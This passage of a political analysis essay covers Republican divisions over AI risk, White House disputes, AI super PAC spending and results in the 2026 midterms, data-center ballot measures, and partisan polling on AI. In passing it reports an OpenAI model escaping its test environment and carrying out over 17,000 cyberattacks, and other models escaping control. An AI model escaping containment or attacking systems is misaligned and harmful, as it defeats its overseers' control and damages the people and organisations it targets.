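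Hawley made that case at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. He predicted that machines would displace truckers, cashiers and entry-level professionals, leaving America with "a new kind of caste system" (UnHerd, 2025). He also attacked transhumanism, the ambition to use technology to go beyond human limits, arguing that it denies the worth of the common man, on which he said the republic depends (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5*, 2025).

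By January 2026 Hawley was recommending that his party take up the issue. In Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026), he names electricity bills and chatbots that harm children as two causes to rally around. When juries found in March that technology platforms had harmed children, he called for banning AI chatbots for minors. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reports that other Republicans preferred parental controls and transparency rules to holding platforms liable, and that the party was also divided over copyright. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) summarizes a Politico report that describes Hawley's "populist push" as exposing a schism in the party.

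Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, shares several of Hawley's concerns. In November 2025 he opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws as a subsidy to big technology companies. He said it would stop states from acting against online censorship, apps that prey on children, theft of creative work, and data centers that use up local power and water. In December he proposed state rules on chatbots and data centers. He has also said that people should reject the idea of AI replacing human beings, which he connects to their God-given rights. Hardly any of his objections depend on AI escaping control.

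Amy Kremer, who now runs a group called Humans First, helped organize the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021, so she is hard to dismiss as an opponent of Trump. In The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*, she says that a ham sandwich from a street corner faces more regulation than AI does. The comparison is rhetorical, since fraud and product liability laws already apply to AI companies, but no federal law requires anyone to test a powerful model before selling it. In the Daily Herald, Republican critics warn that Trump's support for the industry could put him at odds with his grassroots. One of them blames pressure from a "small cabal of tech bros", the populists' counterpart to Sacks's talk of rich donors.

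### Republicans who fear losing control of AI

Some people on the right worry about AI risk itself. Bannon talks about jobs and the power of technology billionaires, but in October 2025 he also signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The statement lists human extinction among the dangers. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it too. This position is far from the package, because superintelligence is the technology the tech right most wants to build.

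Religious conservatives have made a narrower demand. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical leaders with ties to Trump, wrote to him in support of AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but they opposed building autonomous machines that are smarter than people and nobody knows how to control. Their letter shows that someone can welcome rapid progress in medicine and still accept the central worry of AI safety advocates. The letter also rests partly on the belief, which non-religious advocates may not share, that God gave human beings a special place that no machine should take.

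Hawley's work in the Senate goes further than his speeches about workers suggest. His bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would require developers to put advanced models through a federal testing program before release, whereas the administration's tests are voluntary. The program would examine how people could lose control of a model, among other dangers.

Members of Congress have also asked about catastrophe in less public settings. According to an article on Rep. Min's office website, members of both parties voiced fears about AI at a House roundtable in April 2026, and one participant asked the invited experts whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he wanted the federal government to take AI seriously.

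### Republican answers to the hoax posts

Trump's September 2026 posts forced Republicans to say whether they agreed with him about AI risk in particular. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026), which summarizes the channel's report. They gave different reasons:

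- Tillis said "It's not a hoax" and recommended that Trump's advisers look at what Anthropic and other companies had seen.
- John Kennedy of Louisiana described a "Terminator risk", in which AI becomes something like an independent species that no longer works for people.
- Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America".
- Ralph Norman of South Carolina said he didn't see the concerns as a hoax, and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey said that lawmakers shouldn't be "cavalier".
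- Hawley and Nick Langworthy of New York argued that Congress has a legitimate role in regulating AI.

Of these, Kennedy's answer most clearly concerns losing control of AI. Tillis appeals to evidence but doesn't say which danger it points to. Cramer's remark is about public opinion, and a politician could make it while privately agreeing with Trump. Someone can also believe that Congress may regulate AI and still think that extinction is a fantasy.

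A dozen is also a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress. MS NOW's audience leans left, and members who wanted to criticize Trump may have been more willing to talk to its reporters. Tillis was not running again, so he had little to lose. But the others had no obvious need to contradict the president within days of his posts. They could have said nothing, as their colleagues did after the December order.

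Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump, saying the president meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years" and accusing the media of stirring up fears of catastrophe before an election. Johnson's version is much easier to defend than Trump's own statement, which dismissed AI taking over the world and "all other things bad". Someone can reject a ten-year deadline for extinction and still think that models breaking into other companies' computers are a serious problem.

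Other Republicans also questioned the companies' motives. Cruz told Raw Story (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026) that the companies' warnings looked like "rent-seeking", an attempt to use government to keep out competitors. Rick Scott of Florida said businesses had often asked him for regulation when he was governor, always to avoid competition. He also said people with families shouldn't build something that would kill their families. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they planned to sell later. He opposed slowing down because China wouldn't, but he wanted companies to focus their engineering on safety.

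Budd's answer does not fit a single label. He shares the tech right's suspicion of the companies and its belief in the race with China, but he also thinks there is a safety problem for engineers to solve, and on that point he is closer to Anthropic than to Trump.

### The division inside the White House

Trump's own position had changed over the summer. On July 29, after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and carried out more than 17,000 cyberattacks, a reporter asked him about new rules. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls*, quotes him as replying, "We're looking at controls." He called AI development "freewheeling a little bit" but didn't want rules that would let China get ahead. Less than seven weeks later he was calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax, so Republicans who simply followed him would have had to change position quickly.

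Trump's advisers had been arguing about AI policy since at least the spring. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported in May that the treasury secretary thought the administration was responding too slowly to Mythos, Anthropic's hacking model. The Daily Beast describes Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, as undecided and wanting companies to keep the government informed voluntarily. One official described a more fearful group as "AI hawks" who worried about misuse and the technology reaching China.

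Bessent's concerns were largely practical and didn't require any opinion on superintelligence. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that he had warned about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and that Wiles took the warning seriously enough to help reopen communication with Anthropic. A model that finds flaws in banks' software faster than the banks can fix them could let thieves or a foreign government into many banks at once.

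By late June the government was limiting releases. Soon after the government's action against Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. Sacks, the tech right's best-known former official, publicly criticized the administration's policy as too restrictive, while populists criticized it as too lax. He reminded readers of Trump's promise to win the AI race by favoring innovation and wrote, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

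In September, The Atlantic described a cabinet split over whether to regulate AI. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) summarizes that account, in which Wiles and Bessent were open to regulation and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted Washington not to interfere. That description fits Lutnick's record poorly, since his department had imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's models off the market in June. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth doesn't belong with the officials who wanted more safeguards, because he had cut ties with Anthropic over its refusal to drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

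### Vance and Frankenstein

Vance is in the hardest position of anyone in this conflict, because he has friends in both factions and may want both to support him for president. When reporters asked in May 2026 about models that could threaten security, he said that AI had "some downsides" and that the administration was trying to balance safety against innovation (Fortune, 2026). In an interview with a Christian podcaster, he spoke of a "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). That remark was much less cheerful than his speech in Paris, but it was more about people's relationship with AI than the danger of losing control of it.

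On September 14, as AI executives were asking for oversight, Vance said their requests felt like "a bit of a trojan horse", in a clip Rupar (2026) posted. He was kinder about their motives on the *All-In* podcast. He said everyone he knew had told him that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was earnest, and "It's not about regulatory capture." This contradicted the accusation that Sacks, one of the podcast's hosts, had been making for almost a year.

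He mainly argued that companies shouldn't build a monster and then ask for world government to control it, an argument that Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) quotes at length. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, adding that if it was too late, they should build defenses and share them. He complained that companies desperate to protect themselves from Anthropic's hacking tools couldn't access the tools they needed.

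Safety advocates who want to halt AI development could agree with the first half of that. But Amodei argues that if one company stops, its competitors will carry on, so he wants rules that bind all of them. Vance's advice works only if every company able to build the monster follows it voluntarily, including the Chinese companies he doesn't want to lose to.

Vance's point about defenses is stronger, although Anthropic had limited access because the same tools would also help attackers. The administration had tried to solve that problem in its June order with early access for trusted partners, but its export controls then cut off some of the customers Vance was now defending.

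Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, calls this a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump. It may be an act, but in 2024, before he joined Trump's ticket, Vance was already worried about AI companies using regulation against their competitors. Unlike Trump, he accepts that the people warning about AI may be sincere and that what they are building may be dangerous, but he still tells them not to ask the government for regulation.

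## What did AI money and the 2026 midterm elections do to the party divide?

Before the 2026 midterm elections for Congress, people who wanted more AI regulation and people who wanted less both gave money to Republicans and Democrats. They worked mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but not coordinate their spending with candidates. Gage, using a tracker from the publication Transformer, puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million through November 6, three days after the vote. Groups that wanted tighter control of AI companies spent $44.4 million of that, and groups that wanted light regulation spent $27.9 million.

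These totals are approximate, and committees had until December 3 to report later spending. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a different tracker's total of $79 million. Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, according to *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (Semblen, 2026), so the AI groups' share was small, at about 2%.

### Who gave the money

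Leading the Future, the AI industry's main political network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Andreessen and Horowitz, who had endorsed Trump in 2024, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. It says it opposes policies that slow innovation or let China take the lead in AI, and the politicians who support those policies, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). It also wants a national framework for AI, which NOTUS calls a euphemism for preempting state AI laws. The network has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission.

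Leading the Future's total funding is unclear. In April the network claimed that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But its three super PACs had reported $75.8 million by July, according to Citation Needed, a site run by the writer Molly White. The larger figure presumably includes pledges and money for an affiliated nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors.

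Public First is the main network on the safety side. Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit, Public First Action, and Dario Amodei and some of Anthropic's researchers gave to its super PACs. By the end of June the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Public First wants both parties to support binding rules for the companies building the most advanced models, so it copied its opponent's structure, with Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans.

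Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mostly attack candidates. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI company employees, the American Federation of Teachers and a professors' association. Tomorrow Together is led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. Gage classifies both as AI populists. She says they want candidates to be afraid of taking the AI industry's money and Democrats to become known for opposing the industry, so they care much less than Public First about keeping the issue bipartisan.

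### How it divided between the parties

By July, Leading the Future had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats, $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans. Nearly all of the $8 million went against one candidate in a Democratic primary, where another Democrat was sure to win, so the spending was less partisan than it looks.

The industry's money leaned Republican. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found that by late October pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million against Republicans and less than $1 million against Democrats.

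Leading the Future also chose Republicans who were unlikely to annoy Trump. In one set of primaries it pledged $1.5 million to three House candidates, two of whom Trump had already endorsed, in districts that Fox News called reliably Republican. The network had promised to back both parties, but by mid-March it had supported only Republicans in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

### The most expensive fight was among Democrats

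Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. When he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Roughly 30% of all the money that AI super PACs spent in the 2026 elections went into this one primary and had no effect on the balance between the parties.

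The industry beat one of its best-known critics when Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. He later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The industry group spent $8 million to defeat one supporter of regulation and another won, so it gained little unless it aimed to scare other legislators out of writing such laws.

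### The November results

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. As of November 6, with 21 House races still undecided, they had at least 253 House seats, including 43 they took from Republicans (Mesa, 2026, *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts*). They also took seven Senate seats. The table shows the main contests AI groups took part in, using results from Gage and Stan.

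| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost to Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R); Guardrails Alliance against him | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance against her | Buckhout lost |
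| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Ohio Senate | Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance against Jon Husted (R) | Lost to Sherrod Brown (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Colorado 8th, Ohio 7th and Pennsylvania 7th Districts | Public First for three Democrats | All three won |
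| Alabama 2nd, Texas 9th and Texas 35th Districts | Public First for three Republicans | All three lost |
| Maine, Michigan and Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI conservative group: about $2 million for three Republicans | All three lost |

In the general election, Graham of South Carolina got more than three times as much from pro-AI groups as any other candidate in the country. Rouhandeh attributes this to an industry desperate to keep allies, since Graham was not an outstanding champion of AI. Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline". Press reports put Leading the Future's support for Graham at $4.8 million, but the Transformer tracker recorded $3.2 million, so the tracker's total for the industry's side is probably a little low.

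Party explains these results much better than AI does. Every Democrat in the table won, and every Republican lost except Ricketts, whose main opponent was an independent. If voters had cared a lot about a candidate's position on AI, Republicans with safety money should have done clearly better than Republicans with industry money. But four of the five Republicans backed by Public First lost, as did all three backed by Leading the Future. These are too few races to rule out a small difference.

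Voters had plenty of other reasons to reject Republicans. In the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 79,500 people, 44% said they used their House vote to express opposition to Trump. About two-thirds said his policies had made the economy worse, and roughly a third called the war with Iran crucial to their vote.

### What a winning record is worth

All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, and so did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. Gage reports this as 11 for 11 but warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the wave. Husted was on both lists, so the two groups targeted ten people, nine of them Republicans. A group that had attacked the same nine Republicans over any other issue would also have had a perfect record, so the record alone doesn't show that AI was the reason they lost.

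The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. A wave against Republicans can't explain his defeat, so Guardrails Alliance is more likely to have made a difference there, but a single race can't establish much.

Super PACs also improve their records by choosing easy races. A spokesman for the crypto super PAC Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White says such groups spread fairly small sums among likely winners to reward loyalty and look powerful.

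Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, which found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Much of Leading the Future's money went to candidates who were going to win anyway, which may have earned the network some goodwill but had almost no effect on who sits in Congress.

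The industry's defeats are also weak evidence. Flint lost in one of the districts that Fox News had called reliably Republican, which suggests how bad the year was for his party. Leading the Future's advertisements may have helped him, but not enough, or they may have hurt him by giving Guardrails Alliance something to attack. To find out, researchers would have to compare candidates like Flint with equally vulnerable Republicans whom no AI group supported or opposed.

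### Data centers on the ballot

Voters weighed in on AI more directly through 41 local ballot measures about data centers in ten states. By the most common count, 40 of the 41 went against the industry. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Four Ohio communities, including Defiance, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Five others, including Piqua, Urbana and Upper Sandusky, banned data centers outright.

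These three towns are in counties that Trump won easily in 2024, so many of those who voted for the bans must have voted for him too. On this issue, many Republican voters sided with MAGA populists and many Democrats against the president.

The one exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people. Its voters decided, 325 to 105, against requiring an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city could approve a large development. The measure would not have affected a multibillion-dollar data center already coming to Harwood. The mayor, who opposed the measure, objected to people treating the vote as a referendum on data centers, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026).

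News organizations differ on how many ballot measures went against data centers. Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quotes a Fortune count of all but one of 45, while Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts all but two of 41. Both counts show overwhelming opposition. But places usually vote on data centers because residents are already fighting one, so the results overstate national opposition.

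The votes are also weak evidence of people's views on AI risk. Trapnell lists the objections as water and electricity use, noise, land and pressure on the local grid. Someone could have all of these objections to a data center that ran no AI.

### The exit poll question

According to Gage, 56% of voters told NBC's exit poll that "AI and data centers" were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason reports the same finding but words it as "AI data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also uses "AI data centers" when describing its own exit polls. Voters asked about "AI data centers" would probably think of buildings and electricity bills, while those asked about "AI and data centers" could be thinking of a local building site, their jobs or human extinction, and the results wouldn't distinguish between these concerns. With either wording, the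 56% can't be read as the share of voters who were worried about AI risk.

The figure also doesn't mean that AI decided the election. In an October NBC poll, only 3% of voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue. Both results can be true, because a voter can call several things major factors and still care most about prices. People are also more likely to say an issue matters when an interviewer brings it up.

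Reason, a libertarian magazine, likes data centers but argues that anger about them hurt Republicans. It says voters' main worry about data centers is the price of electricity, which is part of the cost of living. But it also reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, which is evidence against its view. It attributes this to Republican candidates having turned against data centers too, so that Democrats couldn't stand out by opposing them. Another possibility is that Democrats in difficult races were more willing to try a new issue.

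CBS News reported that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats. Most self-identified Republicans also opposed having a new data center in their area, but they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Either other issues and party loyalty mattered more to them, or their own candidates had given them no reason to vote for someone else.

Politicians have divided more clearly than voters on data centers. Rouhandeh reports scores for members of Congress on a scale from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, while scores on AI in general were mixed across party lines. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line against data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

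NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports an exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters. The advocacy group Climate Power commissioned the poll, so the exact figure deserves some caution. If the advantage is real, data centers are becoming a Democratic issue even though most Republicans agree with the Democratic position.

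### Does money for both parties loosen the package?

AI money could weaken the party divide because both large spending networks were trying to break the link between party and AI policy. Leading the Future, the industry network, wanted Democrats who would favor light regulation without supporting Trump, and Public First, the safety network, wanted Republicans who would take AI risk seriously. In Florida's 25th District, industry money backed the Democrat and safety money backed the Republican, the reverse of what the party divide would predict.

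A donation doesn't show that the candidate agrees with the donor. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. That was an odd choice for a group founded to discourage regulation, and it looks more like an attempt to build relationships in Congress than to change anyone's mind.

Leading the Future's coalition also weakened. Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, regretted giving it money, according to his adviser Jay Carney. Brockman canceled a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. (Gage's guide, updated after the election, still lists $25 million from the Brockmans, so the canceled donation was probably an additional one.) The network reported no new donations between July and September. Hashim thinks it courted donors from both parties and then alienated some of them with partisan moves.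 He expects its plan for 2028 to be "much more partisan". If he is right, the tech right's money will tie light regulation more closely to the Republican Party.

The safety side's losses among Republicans could have the same effect. Fewer Republicans in Congress will owe Public First anything, so Democrats will probably lead most efforts to regulate AI. Sacks's claim that the alarm about AI is a Democratic campaign also becomes easier to believe when a former Harris aide runs a super PAC that attacks Republicans over AI. The Republicans that Tomorrow Together attacked may have supported bad policies, but a Republican voter who sees its advertisements will still associate criticism of the AI industry with Democrats.

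However, the Republicans backed by Public First lost to Democrats in the general election. Losing primaries to Republicans who dismissed AI risk would have been a much clearer sign that their party no longer tolerates their position. Republicans backed by industry money did just as badly, so Republican strategists have no reason to conclude from these results that supporting AI safety loses votes.

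Democrats can end up with at most 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes there and Trump's signature. Public First therefore still needs Republicans to get binding rules, and Leading the Future still needs Democrats to get a federal law that overrides state AI laws.

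## Do Republican and Democratic voters disagree about AI risk?

In surveys from 2021 to 2026, large shares of both parties said they worried about AI. Democrats now express more worry than Republicans on most questions, although Republicans were the more worried party a few years ago. The gap is widest on questions about Trump or the government's performance, and it nearly disappears on some questions about AI itself. Many Republicans voted against data centers in November, but those votes are little evidence of what they think about AI risk, which polls measure more directly.

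Poll questions about AI often sound alike but measure different things. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque who expects people to overuse AI and worries that it can make them lazy, but who also said "the speed doesn't really bother me." Opp would probably count as worried in a poll that asked whether AI concerned her, but not in one that asked whether it was developing too fast. So comparing a 2025 poll about concern with a 2026 poll about speed can't show how opinion changed.

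### Concern about AI in daily life

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, break down the answers by party, counting independents who lean toward a party as members of it. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned in 2021 and again in 2023, when the shares were 59% and 46%. By June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults, the shares were nearly equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats.

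Republicans and Democrats reached similar levels of concern about AI because Republicans became less concerned after 2023 and Democrats became more concerned. The share of Democrats who were mainly concerned rose 20 points from only 31% in 2021. Three-quarters of that rise came by 2023, while Biden was president and before investors and the Trump campaign had put the package together.

Other polls show that Republicans and Democrats can have similar overall levels of worry but differ in intensity. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats saw at least some risk to society from AI. That result combines people who consider AI somewhat risky with those who consider it very risky. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports levels of concern separately, based on a March 2026 survey of 1,397 adults. It found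 that 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were very or somewhat concerned about AI, an 11-point gap. But 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned, a 21-point gap.

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 59% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports two rounds of interviews about AI's impact on the United States over ten years. In February and March, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected that impact to be negative. In June and July, 41% and 36% did. With about 640 Democrats and 515 Republicans in the sample, chance alone could produce a gap of around seven points, so neither round firmly establishes that the parties differ.

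Republican and Democratic voters differ more on whether they like AI. The Greek Courier (2026) describes a poll of voters from early March 2026 in which 33% of Republicans viewed AI positively and 33% negatively. Among Democrats, 20% viewed it positively and 56% negatively.

Democrats are also much more likely than Republicans to say AI is developing too fast. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said so in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24–28, 2026. That 22-point gap is not a new data point in Pew's series, which is about AI in daily life.

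### Extinction and loss of control

In August 2023, WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported a YouGov survey in which similar shares of Democrats (75%) and Republicans (78%) believed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race.

Liberals and conservatives have moved apart on AI risk since 2023. That year, concern that AI would end humanity stood at 42% among liberals and 45% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Conservatives were about as worried as before, even though prominent people on their side had spent two years dismissing the danger.

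This poll is the best evidence that Americans have begun to divide politically over the risk of extinction from AI, because it covers that risk specifically and has results from two dates. But it measures ideology rather than party. Moderate Democrats don't count as liberals, so the gap between the parties is probably smaller than the 17 points between liberals and conservatives.

A 2026 YouGov survey found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. The question did not name AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

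*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll, found that 38% of adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The poll was released on September 30, two weeks after Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

That total of 73% limits how partisan the worry can be. If the parties are equal in size and independents answer like the average American, at least 46% of Republicans must be concerned, even if every Democrat is. The parties could still differ widely or not at all, but Democrats can't be the only ones who fear for human survival.

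The wording of a poll question about AI risk can matter more than the respondent's party. About two-thirds of respondents to a September poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026). But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in late May and early June thought extinction from AI was likely. Someone can consider a disaster unlikely and still be concerned about it, as most people with fire insurance are. Politicians who disagree about whether the public fears AI could therefore each cite a poll in support.

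In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but ranked at least two other issues above it, while about 2% expected extinction and named AI as a top issue. The reason is unclear. Voters may think politicians can't do anything about extinction, or they may readily answer "likely" when a pollster asks about something that feels remote.

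People also worry more about humans using AI to harm humanity (52% in Quinnipiac's September poll) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also mentioned the killer robots in *The Terminator*.

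Most voters in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called this extremely or very important, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. The parties were also close on protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed on the environment, which mattered more to Democrats, and on the economy and competition with China, which mattered more to Republicans.

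### Regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said too little, according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). By June and July, the figures were 80% and 58%.

In the summer round, only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans thought there was too much regulation, but 31% of Republicans said the amount was about right, compared with 12% of Democrats. This suggests that Republican voters are more satisfied than Democrats with what the government is doing, but have not adopted the tech right's complaint that rules are stifling the industry.

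In a May 2026 POLITICO poll, only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to leave AI regulation to the market, while about three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to work out. Trump voters split 42% to 42% on whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks.

POLITICO also separated Trump voters who identify with the MAGA movement from those who don't. Among non-MAGA Trump voters, 54% wanted to make sure that AI is safe and well regulated even if China develops it faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42% choosing safety and 42% choosing speed even if it meant fewer safeguards. The package's emphasis on speed therefore has more support among MAGA voters than among Trump's other voters.

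The gap between Republican and Democratic voters on AI regulation depends heavily on the question. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked whether the government was "doing enough to regulate the use of AI", and 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said it wasn't, a gap of 29 points. The gap was only nine points when Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, with 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans saying yes. Unlike Gallup's question about what the government should do, Quinnipiac's asked people to judge what the government, then led by Trump, was already doing.

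After Trump returned to office, Democrats became more likely than Republicans to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to do so in 2024, under Biden, compared with 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats in February 2026, under Trump. These answers may reflect people's feelings about the president as much as their knowledge of AI policy.

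A Pew survey from March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, supports this reading. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats, so more Democrats trusted the EU than their own country on this issue. Most Republicans and most Democrats distrusted China.

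Preemption, the tech right's main demand of Congress, divides voters much less than it divides politicians. When Annenberg asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should lead AI regulation, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose the federal government. In each party, 15% chose the states and the rest weren't sure. In POLITICO's poll, by contrast, Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to prefer federal rules, by 59% to 51%. Neither poll suggests that voters have a firm partisan view, and those who want Washington to lead may not want it to cancel state laws before it has written its own.

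### Trust in AI companies

Republicans used to trust AI companies about as much as Democrats did, but they now trust them more. In Pew's 2024 survey, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, that share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats.

The Axios Harris Poll 100, which rates the reputations of the country's most visible companies, shows a similar change for particular firms. Axios reports that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. These are points on a reputation score, so they can't be compared directly with percentages of people in other polls.

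Anthropic is the exception, with a gap of only 1 point in 2026 and a much better overall rank than OpenAI (15th against 68th). The gap was this small even though Trump had publicly accused the company of endangering American lives a few months earlier. Perhaps many Republicans hadn't heard about the quarrel or didn't mind a company refusing to help with domestic surveillance.

Trust in a company is also an indirect measure of views on AI risk. A customer may think OpenAI makes a good product and treats users fairly, and still fear what its models could do in ten years. By September, after several companies had disclosed that their models had escaped control, 74% of adults told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

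### Approval of politicians

Republicans and Democrats disagree most when a question names politicians. Annenberg's spring survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better. That 65-point gap was still the smallest of the eight; the gap was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. On regulating AI, 22% of each party thought she would have done about the same, compared with around 6% on immigration.

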